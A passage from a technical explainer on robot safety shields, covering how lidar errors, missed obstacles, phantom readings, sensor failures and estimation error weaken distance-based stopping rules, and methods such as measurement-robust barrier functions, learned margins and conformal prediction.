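- NaN ("not a number") for an invalid or missing measurement
- plus infinity when the sensor detects nothing in range.

Before this convention, sensor drivers commonly reported the maximum range when no signal came back, so a reading of 8 m from a sensor with an 8 m maximum could mean a wall at 8 m or no detection at all.

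Programs often discard the distinction between an invalid reading, a clear beam and an object too close to measure. The usual check keeps a reading only if it lies between the sensor's minimum and maximum range, and the special values for all three cases fail it. Nav2's *scan.cpp* (2022) applies this check and turns only the remaining readings into obstacle points, so an invalid beam, or one that hit something too close to measure, has the same effect as a clear one. The same shield can also read a grid map of the surroundings, where it treats unknown cells as obstacles by default.

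The way the rule is coded affects what the robot does when the distance d is NaN, because any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A program that brakes if d is less than 1.0 m will not brake, but one that drives on only if d is greater than 1.0 m will stop. For ordinary numbers, the two programs behave the same except when d is exactly 1.0 m.

Information can also disappear before it reaches the shield. A conversion script in the ROS documentation rewrites every reading above the maximum range as "nothing in range", though a comment in the script notes that such a reading could also be invalid. In the ROS forum thread *What does 'nan' mean in lidar's scan data?*, kane_choigo (2021) reported that replacing all NaN readings with the maximum range worked. One reply listed bright light and poorly reflecting surfaces as other possible causes of NaN. The substitution might never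 cause trouble in a room without either, so the fault would be hard to find by testing there.

### Missed obstacles

When an obstacle is missing from the data altogether, like the box in the parcel robot's corridor, the over-reading has no useful bound.

The rule can be given a wrong distance even when the sensor is working perfectly. A lidar that scans one horizontal plane cannot detect a tabletop above that plane or a staircase going down, so Chandra and colleagues warn against reading their obstacle map as a guarantee of clearance. Mounting errors make this worse. The humanoid model allows for a rotation of up to 5°, and a lidar tilted upwards by that much scans 9 cm higher at a distance of 1 m, which may be enough to pass over a low box. A partly blocked view can also hide obstacles. Losing 20° straight ahead hides a strip 35 cm wide at 1 m.

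Thin objects are another weak point. Chandra and colleagues' lidar takes about 43 readings across 60°, so neighbouring beams are 2.4 cm apart at 1 m, and a chair leg 3 cm wide produces only one or two points. By default, Nav2's shield needs four points in the zone before it acts. A single leg would produce four only when the robot is within about 0.4 m, but the example robot needs 0.7 m to stop.

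The few readings that a thin object does produce may also be wrong. A lidar beam is a narrow cone, and at an edge part of it hits the object while the rest continues to the background. The humanoid model replaces the true range r of an affected reading with

r′ = (1 − t)r + t·r_bg,

where r_bg is the range of the background and t is a random number between 0 and 0.7. For an object at 1.0 m in front of a background at 1.5 m, the reading can be as high as 1.35 m, an over-reading of 0.35 m. A wide box still has correct readings in its middle, and the rule uses the nearest one, but a chair leg is almost all edge.

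### Phantom obstacles and spoofing

A phantom obstacle makes the rule act when there is nothing to avoid. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel simulate this by setting 12% of the beams in a 40° forward cone to 0.10 m in some scans. If phantoms appeared in 20% of the example robot's scans, a simple veto would trigger braking twice a second on average, and the robot would lurch along the corridor or stop altogether. A phantom behind the robot can do more harm, because it prevents the robot from backing away from an approaching person and leaves it stuck.

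An attacker can cause either kind of error. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes attacks that inject points shaped like a real object into lidar data or move the points of an existing object. Injected points create a phantom, and moving an object's points further away creates an over-reading. Lidar object detectors recognise a car wherever it appears, so they still detect it at the false position.

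Comparing the lidar with a camera may not expose the attack, because if the attacker shifts the car's lidar position along the camera's line of sight, it still lines up with the car in the image. Hallyburton and Pajic found that an attacker could shift a car by more than 40 m while its outline kept an overlap score above 0.9 with the camera's detection, where 1 is a perfect match. They propose comparing relations between objects, such as which of two vehicles is in front, and show in a simulated scene that this exposes a displaced van. A bound E that comes from ordinary sensor tests does not cover attacks, because an attacker can choose an error that the tests never produced.

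### Collisions against needless stops

Over-readings, delays and missed obstacles tend to cause collisions, while under-readings and phantoms cause needless stops. With a given sensor, a designer who reduces one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose the robot scans ten times a second, phantoms appear independently in 20% of scans, and the shield responds only when three scans in a row agree. Phantoms appear in three consecutive scans only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so false alarms drop from two a second to about one every 12.5 seconds. But the shield also responds to a real box two scans later. In that 0.2 s the robot travels another 0.2 m, so it stops 0.1 m from the box instead of 0.3 m. If the sensor misses the box in 30% of scans, three consecutive scans all show it only 34% of the time, so the delay is often longer.

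Requiring several points in one scan works the same way. It filters out stray readings, but also the one or two true readings from a chair leg. Treating empty beams as obstacles has the reverse effect. The robot stops for a box that reflects nothing, but it also stops in front of open space. A more accurate sensor or an independent channel that fails at different times can reduce both missed obstacles and false stops.

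A detection test must count positive results both with and without an object present. Chandra and colleagues tried a check that was positive when at least three forward readings were 1.10 m or less. It was positive in all 1,878 scans with a test object present, and also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture stood within range. They point out that this confirms only that something nearby kept returning a signal, not that the lidar detected the test objects.

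## Which sensor should the rule read, and what should it do if that sensor fails?

If the lidar misses the box in the corridor, a shield that reads the same lidar misses it too. A designer can take the distance from the perception module's output, from the raw data of the policy's sensor, or from an independent channel, meaning a sensor and processing path that share no components with those feeding the policy.

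### Three sources for the distance

Suppose the lidar returns a few points from the box, but the perception network treats them as noise. A rule that reads the network's output would pass the command for full speed, while a rule that reads the raw points would brake because it does not depend on the network. Raw data does not help if the lidar returns nothing from the box. Only an independent channel, such as a row of ultrasonic sensors in the bumper, can then stop the robot.

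A rule that reads only raw distances cannot use the perception network's output, which may be able to distinguish a plastic strip curtain from a wall and estimate how fast a person is walking. The rule must therefore stop for the curtain and assume the highest walking speed for anything that might be a person.

Two detection methods can share a point of failure that is hard to notice. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless race car whose software searches the lidar data for opponents in two ways, by grouping neighbouring points and with a neural network. If the network misses a car, the grouping program may still find it. But both work on the point cloud after a filter has cut it from 200,000 points to about 4,000, removing dust, reflections and everything outside the track. If the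 filter wrongly removed a real car's points, neither could find the car. The team also runs a detection program on radar data, partly because the rear wing creates blind spots for the lidar.

Two sensors can also share a power supply, a clock, a cable or a computer. In *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*, NVIDIA says its robot computer contains a safety processor that is physically isolated from the main processor and has its own power, clocks and data connections. The company also offers software that monitors a workplace through fixed cameras. Dirt on the robot's lidar does not affect those cameras, but a robot that uses them depends on a data link to them.

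### How a shared cause weakens a second sensor

Suppose the lidar and a second sensor each miss one box in 1,000, and the robot brakes if either detects the box. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same box with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one box in a million.

Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects both sensors at once, such as dust in the air or a dip in the supply voltage. These shared causes make both sensors miss one box in 10,000. Separate faults coincide less than once in a million boxes, which hardly changes the total, so the second sensor reduces the misses by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

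In general, if each sensor misses with probability p and a fraction β of the misses have a shared cause, both miss with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term dominates unless β is very small. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same dust would leave the result at about one in 10,000, while halving β would halve it. Two different kinds of sensor are therefore usually better than two identical ones, which would both miss the same glass door.

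A robot that brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle will brake for false detections from both. If each sensor reports a false obstacle in 1% of scans, the robot brakes needlessly in about 2%. A majority vote among three sensors produces fewer false detections and fewer missed obstacles than a single sensor. If each sensor errs independently in 1% of scans, the majority is wrong in about 0.03%. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the majority is wrong in about 0.12%.

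### A verified safety module on a real robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a shield that reads the same lidar as the policy. They wanted to steer robots with foundation models, which are very large networks pretrained on text or images. These networks are far too big for today's verification tools, so the team split the policy in two. A large controller turns an image and a written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, a network with two layers of 32 units, then chooses the action from these numbers and the readings of a safety sensor.

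Before the robot drives, a program called ε-ProVe analyses only the small module, searching for regions of the input in which the module never chooses a forbidden action. The analysis covers every list of numbers that the controller could produce, so the result holds even if the large network completely misreads the image. The certificate is statistical, and in the simulated tasks the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. Outside that region, a shield checks each action during the drive and replaces the forbidden ones, as in the earlier method of Corsi, Amir and colleagues.

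For indoor driving, the safety sensor is a lidar reduced to 11 rays, spaced 18° apart across the forward half-circle. The rules forbid driving forward when the three middle rays read 0.2 m or less. Similar rules for the rays on each side forbid both driving forward and turning towards that side. The threshold does not depend on speed, but the simulated robot moves at only about 0.25 m/s.

ε-ProVe certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the input space in the simulated tasks, which took from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. Without a shield, the policies broke the rules or collided in up to 2.7% of episodes, and with it they never did. The effect on the task varied. Success fell by about two percentage points for two policies, but from 80.1% to 68.2% for one built on a ready-made model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The shield had replaced only 1.13% of that policy's actions,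 so a few replacements can spoil many runs.

The real robot was a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m with three goals marked on the floor. The large controller processed only the instruction, not an image, and an infrared tracking system supplied the robot's position. ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the input space, at a lower confidence of 97.6%. In 18 runs with the shield on, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. With the shield off, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. Corsi, Kim and Fox give no separate count of runs without the shield, but if there were also 18, five ended in a collision. With the shield on, the runs that would have ended in a collision seem to have failed in some other way, perhaps by running out of time.

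Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15% (a one-sided 95% limit), because at any higher rate r, the chance of 18 clean runs, (1 − r)¹⁸, is below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean runs. The comparison with the unshielded runs is more convincing. If there were 18 runs of each kind and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time.

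In one run the tracking system reported a wrong position, and the robot's position estimate drifted. The robot still avoided the obstacles because the rule needs only lidar distances. The same fault would have affected the rule in the study's simulated outdoor task, where the rule uses position and heading to keep a four-legged robot 2 m from the edge of its area. A position error of 3 m could let that robot walk out of the area.

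The real-robot results don't include a lidar failure, but the way the software prepares the lidar data suggests that such a failure would be dangerous. If a ray has no valid reading, the software sets it to 3 m, the maximum. If dirt blocked the middle rays, the rule for those rays would therefore no longer forbid driving forward. The certificate would not forbid it either, because it treats driving forward as safe when the rays read 3 m.

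Even a working lidar gives this shield an incomplete view. Each ray is typically the average of about five neighbouring beams, so the rules use about 55 of the 540 forward-facing beams. At 0.2 m, neighbouring rays are 6 cm apart, so the shield can miss a chair leg standing between them. The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken at about ten a second. If a person steps in front of a robot that had open space ahead, the average stays above 0.2 m until the last scan without the person drops out, 0.2 to 0.4 s later.

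### Detecting a failed sensor

A shield can respond to a failed sensor only if it detects the failure. A time-out detects when a sensor stops sending data, but the trigger distance must include how far the robot travels during the time-out. At 1 m/s, a time-out of 0.2 s increases the example robot's trigger distance from 1.0 m to 1.2 m.

A counter can detect data that arrive on time but never change. Ali, Jardali and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing*, describe a race car whose software modules send heartbeat messages to show that they are running. The main computer also sends the car's low-level controller a number that goes up with every message. If a lidar included such a number in each scan, the shield could identify an old scan even when a faulty driver had given it a new timestamp.

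Plausibility checks compare a reading with its expected value. If the wheel sensor measures 1 m/s and the lidar scans ten times a second, a wall ahead should come 10 cm closer with each scan. If it does not, either the wheel sensor or the lidar is wrong. An alarm that goes off when the share of valid readings drops might detect a film like the one on Chandra and colleagues' wheelchair lidar, but it might also go off in a large hall where few surfaces are within range.

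Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, combine several such checks on a full-size driverless race car. Their checks monitor the car's own position and speed, not its distance from other cars. The position comes from satellite navigation and from matching lidar scans to a map. Wheel sensors and an optical sensor measure the speed, and an inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. Every signal has a flag, which is 1 if the signal is valid and recent and 0 otherwise. The flags determine how the car drives:

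| Missing signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Satellite position only | normal driving |
| Lidar position only | normal driving |
| Optical speed | reduced speed |
| Both positions | emergency stop |
| Wheel speed | emergency stop |
| Inertial sensor | emergency stop |

At reduced speed, the planner and controller also use stricter acceleration limits. In an emergency stop, the car abandons its planned path and brakes immediately, keeping its heading as steady as it can.

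The software also orders an emergency stop if the optical speed differs too much from the wheel speed or from the software's own estimate. It waits until a set share of the recent samples exceeds the limit, so that a single spike doesn't stop the car. A missing optical sensor, by contrast, only slows the car. This difference makes sense because the software can leave out a sensor it has detected as missing, but when two speeds differ, it may not be able to determine which to leave out. Its own estimate is little help in deciding, since both sensors feed into it.

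Another check compares each measurement with the value the software predicted. A moderate difference slows the car. The car stops if the satellite and lidar positions both have large errors, but not if only the satellite position does, because the lidar position can take over. If the checks lead to different responses, the car uses the most cautious one. Shan and colleagues describe this logic as part of their real-vehicle deployment but report no test of it. A distance shield could work the same way, with a lidar and a radar in place of the two position sources.

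### Slow down, stop or hand over

Slowing down helps only if a working sensor can still see far enough ahead. Suppose the example robot's lidar has failed and its ultrasonic sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 0.6 m away. The trigger distance must then be no more than 0.6 m:

0.3 + 0.2v + v²/2 ≤ 0.6,

which allows a speed of up to 0.6 m/s. If no sensor can measure the distance ahead, the robot has to stop.

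A robot may have to decide to stop based on very little information. At a race event in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, a car from the Unimore team lost its inertial measurements for 400 ms as it entered a bend. A position estimate that relied on them drifted off the track, although the car was still on it. The software detected the fault, excluded that estimate and stopped the car safely using only a model of its motion. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) recreates the fault in simulation but leaves out that stop. The simulated car continued for a while with only a small position error, until its uncertainty passed a limit of 0.03 m² (a standard deviation of about 17 cm) and triggered a safety stop. Raising that limit would prevent some needless stops but make a crash more likely.

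After a stop, either a person or the robot itself must decide when it may move again. *BUDD-e* (2025) describes a robot that guides visually impaired people indoors. Its supervisory program enters a "lost" state when the position estimate becomes poor and leaves it when the estimate recovers. If the robot stops because it has lost track of its user, it waits for a person to confirm before moving on, but after stopping for an obstacle it restarts by itself once it finds a way round. Human confirmation would also suit a failed obstacle sensor, because a robot may have no reliable way to check that the sensor is working again.

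A person can also take over the driving, but that takes time. Ali and colleagues could override their car's commands with a joystick at the base station. At its top speed of 206 km/h, the car travels 57 m for every second the person takes to react. Handing control to a person is therefore more realistic once the machine has slowed down or stopped.

### When stopping is dangerous

Ali and colleagues matched their car's response to the fault. If the planning program crashed, the car would come to a controlled stop along the stored racing line. If the car lost track of its position, it could no longer follow that line, so it would brake and hold the last steering command.

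Before a competition at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, the software that carries messages between the car's programs froze intermittently, and the counter reached the low-level controller late. The controller went into emergency mode, applied the brakes and locked the steering at the last command. The car crashed because it was coming out of the second turn, where the correct steering angle changes continuously. A lost sensor could trigger the same response as this software fault.

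A better fallback on a bend is to brake along a path that the car planned before the fault. Hoffmann and colleagues' planner computes an emergency path as well as the normal one. A car that keeps its latest emergency path can follow it to a stop without new obstacle data, as long as it can still determine its position. However, the path doesn't account for an opponent who has moved since it was planned.

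Slower robots can also stop in the wrong place. A delivery robot that stops on a level crossing or in a forklift lane is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. For these machines, the fallback action has to be something like "leave the lane, then stop", which requires enough working sensors to find the way out.

### Protective fields in factories

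ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) sets safety requirements, and ways to verify them, for driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. These vehicles often carry a safety laser scanner, which is a lidar with a built-in distance rule. An engineer programs a protective field around the vehicle, and the scanner triggers a stop when anything enters it. The stop does not depend on the navigation computer if the scanner acts on the brakes through a separate safety controller. But the policy and the rule still share a sensor if the navigation software also uses the scanner's distance measurements.

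According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a safety function that includes a scanner of this type can reach at most performance level d or safety integrity level 2. These grades come from the standards for safety-related control systems, and both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for a function in frequent use. That limit covers only faults in the safety equipment, so a function can meet it even though the scanner cannot detect a tabletop above the plane it sweeps.

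Another standard, EN ISO 13855, relates the position of a safeguard to the speed at which people approach it. *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* explains how engineers use it to set the length of a vehicle's protective field. The vehicle's stopping distance is usually the largest part of that length, and the scanner's reaction time adds to it. According to the article, vehicles with short fields can work closer together, need less clear space and stop less often. A factory owner therefore has a commercial reason to keep the field as short as the calculation allows.

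Industrial vehicles can recover from an ordinary protective stop without help. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes a robot that waits at least two seconds after something enters its laser zone, checks that it has room to manoeuvre and plans a path around the obstacle. If it finds no path, it abandons the job and waits for a new one.

Many scanners store several fields and switch between them. DigiKey's *How Safety Laser Scanners Can Protect People and Machines* mentions one with up to 70 sets of zones, which lets a mobile robot adjust the monitored area to its speed and surroundings. The example robot might set its field to its trigger distance, which is 1.0 m at 1 m/s and 0.525 m at 0.5 m/s.

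The rule then depends on the speed sensor too. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 0.5 m/s while the robot is driving at 1 m/s, the scanner works correctly but uses the short field, so it doesn't detect the box until it is 0.525 m away. The robot covers 0.2 m while it reacts, has 0.325 m left for braking, and hits the box at about 0.6 m/s.

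## Can a wider margin cover the perception error?

A shield can keep its full clearance with an imperfect sensor if it subtracts the largest possible error, ε, from each reading before it applies the rule.

For a robot whose barrier condition limits its approach speed to α(d − d_min), the limit becomes

v ≤ α(d_read − ε − d_min).

With α = 1 per second, a reading of 1.5 m and d_min = 0.3 m, the ordinary speed limit is 1.2 m/s. Allowing for an error of 0.4 m lowers it to 0.8 m/s. If the sensor is over-reading by the full 0.4 m, the obstacle is really 1.1 m away, and 0.8 m/s is the speed the rule permits at that distance. If the reading is correct, the robot drives a third slower than it needs to. If the sensor is under-reading by 0.4 m, the obstacle is 1.9 m away and the robot could safely go twice as fast.

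### Errors in direction

Subtracting ε is enough for a robot driving straight at an obstacle, because only the distance matters. A robot that can move in any direction may also misjudge the obstacle's direction. In an earlier example, the shield allowed a robot to slide past a box 0.8 m ahead while moving at 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s sideways. If the robot and the box are treated as points, and the box is really 0.2 m further to the side towards which the robot is sliding, part of the sideways motion brings the robot closer without the shield detecting it. The gap then shrinks at 0.63 m/s, but the barrier condition allows only 0.52 m/s at that distance. Faster sideways motion would increase the undetected part of the approach speed.

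Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, modified the barrier condition to cover both kinds of error. Write x for the robot's true state, which includes quantities such as position and speed, and x̂ for the estimate of it. The rate at which h changes has a part p(x) that does not depend on the command and a part q(x)·u that does:

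dh/dt = p(x) + q(x)·u.

For a robot that can set its velocity directly, p is zero and q is an arrow of length 1 pointing away from the obstacle.

Safety requires p + q·u + αh ≥ 0 at the true state, but the shield can only evaluate this sum at the estimate. Dean and colleagues assume that the estimate is never further than ε from the true state. They also assume that p, q and h change by at most K_p, K_q and K_h per unit of change in the state. Replacing the estimate with the true state can then lower the sum by at most ε(K_p + αK_h + K_q‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The shield therefore demands that much in reserve:

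p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(K_p + αK_h) + εK_q‖u‖.

The first term on the right is the same for every command. The second grows with the size of the command, because a slight error in direction has a larger effect when the command is larger. For the robot driving straight ahead, K_p and K_q are zero and K_h is 1, so the condition reduces to subtracting ε from the reading.

The shield still has to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. This problem remains convex, meaning that any average of two permitted commands is also permitted, because the size of an average is never more than the average of the sizes. It therefore has a single nearest command, and a solver cannot get stuck at a worse one. Standard solvers handle this type of problem, a second-order cone program, quickly enough to run while the robot drives.

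The extra caution can slow the robot considerably. With ε = 0.2 m, the sliding robot's nearest permitted command drops to about 0.11 m/s forwards and 0.26 m/s sideways. One reason is that K_q is a single number for the whole safe region. The direction to the box changes fastest at 0.3 m, the closest permitted distance, and the robot has to allow for that rate even at 0.8 m.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If εK_q is at least the length of q, a bigger command adds at least as much to the right side as to the left. For the sliding robot this happens once ε reaches 0.3 m, and the robot is then in a stuck state whenever its estimated spare distance is below ε. Dean and colleagues note that designers often let the shield break the condition at a heavy penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

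The theory also assumes that the motors can deliver commands of any size. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) combines the method with backup sets, which keep a machine in states from which a prepared manoeuvre can still bring it to safety. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers limited commands and estimation error together.

### Tying the bound to training data

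Dean and colleagues also ask how much training data a perception module needs for the bound to hold. Their module learns from camera images labelled with the state in which the camera took them. They model its error at state x as at most

Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of x. The first term allows for the difference between x and its neighbours. The second reflects noise in the labels, which averages out as examples accumulate.

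From the barrier function and the model of the robot, a designer can calculate the largest error ε̄ at each state for which the condition is sure to have a solution. The training data must then satisfy

N > (σ/(ε̄ − Lγ))².

With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a state that tolerates an error of 0.2 needs 12 examples nearby, while one that tolerates only 0.1 needs 101. The designer should therefore collect images most densely around the states that tolerate the least error, instead of spreading them evenly.

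The error model is a simplification. Dean and colleagues derive a bound of this form for a basic averaging method. The bound holds with high probability for any one image, and they say that extending it to a whole region is not trivial. The derivation also assumes that the label noise averages to zero, so it does not cover a sensor that mislabels every image in the same direction.

They tested the method only in simulation, on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The safe region limited its tilt and rate of tilt, and there were no obstacles. In one test they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle (about 11 degrees, if the angle is in radians). In the other, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. In both tests the Segway left the safe region with an ordinary barrier function and stayed inside with the measurement-robust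 one.

In the second test, the filter assumed a maximum error of 0.2, but the largest error in the run was 0.201, so strictly the guarantee did not apply. The team also estimated the constants K from slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss steeper slopes between those points.

### Later methods

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does, and that its guarantee ends when the error exceeds the assumed bound. They replace the right side of the condition with γ₁‖q‖ + γ₂‖q‖², where the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. For errors up to some size, the robot stays in the original safe region. For a further range of larger errors, it stays in a larger region that grows with the error, so the clearance shrinks gradually. A designer can build this shield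 without knowing ε, but needs ε to calculate how much clearance remains.

If the error is small, large values of γ waste much of the available space. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor 2 m wide, with a target path that swung beyond both walls. The errors always made the robot seem closer to the middle than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left the corridor at an error setting of only 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, it stayed close to the centre line and hardly followed the path.

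In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot drives. Their program samples possible states around the current estimate and calculates how much the shield's command would differ between them. It then picks the γ₁ and γ₂ that keep the enlarged region as small as possible. This approach again needs an error bound. They take it from visual-inertial odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from a camera and motion sensors.

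*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several of these shields on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly around an obstacle. Each figure comes from 1,000 flights.

| Shield | Collisions, error setting 0.1 | Collisions, error setting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% |
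| Fixed terms, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% |
| Fixed terms, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% |
| Terms adjusted in flight | 0% | 15.7% |
| Learned term | 0% | 0% |

The comparison leaves out the 2020 method, which Rober and colleagues describe as difficult or impossible to construct when errors are large.

Their own learned term comes from a neural network that takes the state estimate and the error bound and outputs a number for the right side of the barrier condition. The network first learns to imitate a worst-case calculation over the possible states. Training in simulated drives then adjusts it, with penalties for getting too close to the obstacle, changing the policy's command and making the term larger than necessary. The result has no formal guarantee, but the network can output only positive numbers, so the shield is never more permissive than an ordinary barrier function using the same estimate.

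The team also tried it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which walked between two obstacles using only its own estimate of its movement. That estimate fell short of the true distance by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten runs with an ordinary barrier function and in none of ten with the learned term. This is weak evidence that the learned term helps, because even if the two shields were equally good, all three collisions would fall among the ordinary runs about one time in ten.

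### The bound describes a working sensor

In the Go2 experiment, the team set the error bound ε to cover the offset they had added and the drift that grew during each run. In ordinary use, the designer doesn't know the robot's error in advance and has to derive ε from recorded data, either with a formula like Dean and colleagues' or with conformal prediction, which sets a bound from past errors. If the designer recorded that data with all the sensors working, ε reflects only the errors of working sensors.

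A failed sensor can push the perception error past that bound. With a dirty lens, the perception module still outputs an estimate, and the shield still subtracts the same ε. For one mapping program that Felix and colleagues tested, a margin based on lightly degraded lidar scans would have been about twenty times too small under extreme degradation. Dean and colleagues' proof also assumes that each image belongs to only one state, but a covered lens produces nearly the same image everywhere.

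If the lidar misses the parcel robot's box at 0.9 m, it measures the wall at 4.9 m instead. With ε = 0.4 m and α = 1 per second, the speed limit is 4.2 m/s, far above the robot's top speed. Only a margin of 4 m would cover the error, and the robot would then have to stay 4.3 m away from everything it detected.

A fault detector can help because Dean and colleagues' condition lets ε vary with the measurement. If a timeout or a drop in valid readings indicates a fault, the system can raise ε until the speed limit reaches zero. The margin then covers ordinary errors, and the detector covers failures except those it misses.

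### A margin that adapts to the space

Even when the sensors work properly, a wide margin keeps the robot out of narrow spaces. The doorway in the earlier example leaves 0.4 m on each side of the robot, enough for a d_min of 0.3 m. With ε = 0.4 m, the robot needs a measured clearance of 0.7 m on each side, so the doorway would have to be 0.6 m wider.

Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, demonstrated this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They compared their system, which learns its margin, with NavDP, an earlier system with a fixed margin of 0.5 m. Both generate many possible paths from colour and depth images, score them and follow the best. Hu and colleagues defined narrowness as the smallest width the robot can safely pass through divided by the width of the passage. At 0.60, the robot got through with both systems. At 0.75,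 where the passage was a third wider than the safe minimum, it stalled with NavDP but got through with the learned margin. At 0.90, it did not get through with either. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

The learned margin at each point on a path is

0.1 m + a positive number from a small neural network.

The network's inputs are the clearance at that point, how quickly the clearance changes nearby and how far along the path the point lies. The training score penalizes a path for every point closer to an obstacle than the margin, for approaching the 0.1 m limit too quickly, and for jerky movement or detours. It also penalizes any difference between the margin and the actual clearance, which lowers the margin in corridors and raises it in open rooms.

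This margin therefore differs from ε, which bounds the perception error. The margin shrinks in a corridor because the corridor is narrow, however accurately the camera measures the walls, and none of the network's inputs describes the state of the sensor. An error bound would stay at 0.4 m in the same corridor unless the measurements there were better.

The learned margin helped the robot reach its goal. In 300 simulated episodes in one set of buildings, Hu and colleagues' system succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% for NavDP. Without the part of the score that ties the margin to the clearance, success fell to 63.3%. In a cluttered real laboratory, the humanoid reached its goal in eight of ten runs with their system and six with NavDP. These results do not separate collisions from timeouts, so the smaller margins may have prevented stalls but caused some more collisions.

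### Does a learned margin defeat the purpose?

If a neural network sets the distance in the rule, any doubt about how networks behave in unfamiliar scenes also applies to the rule. Hu and colleagues address this by setting a fixed physical minimum of 0.1 m for the margin, and they attribute the robot's failure to pass at 0.90 to this limit.

The formula guarantees the floor during training, when the system has exact distances from the simulator. When the robot drives, it instead uses a second network that learned to predict the formula's scores from colour and depth images and candidate paths. That network doesn't measure clearance or enforce a minimum, so a wrong prediction could give the highest score to a path that passes within 0.1 m of an obstacle. The floor influences the robot's choices but is not a hard constraint. Making it one would require a separate shield that checks measured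 distances after the network has chosen a path, and 0.1 m would leave that shield little room for measurement error.

A safer arrangement lets the network tighten the rule but never loosen it, as Rober and colleagues' learned term does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) applies the same principle to braking and turning. A program calculates the distance to the obstacles directly, and a network subtracts a correction for the robot's motion that can never be negative. Too large a correction makes the robot needlessly cautious, and with too small a correction it may brake too late, but the space occupied by a known obstacle never counts as safe. If the lidar misses a box, however, the calculation leaves it out, so the distance is already too long before the network subtracts anything.

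## Can a shield allow for several possible states of the world?

A margin does not help when the perception module misses an obstacle. For example, a dim camera image may fit an empty corridor about as well as one with a box in it. A shield can consider every state that fits the image, or a probability for each state, instead of relying on a single estimate. It can then look for a command that is acceptable across those states.

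### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. The designer first runs the perception module on calibration data, which are readings with known true answers that were not used in training. Each reading gets a nonconformity score, which is higher when the prediction is worse. *SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a method for drones in caves and collapsed buildings, defines this score as the predicted clearance minus the true clearance, so a high score means that the module overestimated the free space.

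Suppose a designer has 99 such scores and the 90th smallest is 0.12 m. If the next reading comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than 0.12 m, and a shield that subtracts 0.12 m from every reading covers the error nine times out of ten. In general, with k calibration scores and a permitted miss rate δ, the bound is the score at position

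(k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. The method needs no formula for the distribution of errors and no knowledge of how the network works. It does need exchangeability, which means that the calibration scores and the new score would be equally likely to occur in any order. It also needs enough data, because a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration scores.

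The same method works for a network that chooses between named states. The score can then be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state. If the bound is 0.93, the prediction for a new image is the set of states to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.07. For an image rated 90% "empty", 8% "box on the left" and 2% "box on the right", the set contains "empty" and "box on the left". A blurred image usually gives a larger set.

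The coverage percentage is an average over all readings. If a tenth of the scenes are dim, a set with 95% coverage may contain the true state in 99% of the bright scenes and only 59% of the dim ones. The percentage also applies to single readings, not whole drives. At ten readings a second, a set with 99.5% coverage still misses the true state once every 20 seconds on average.

### A shield that reads a set of states

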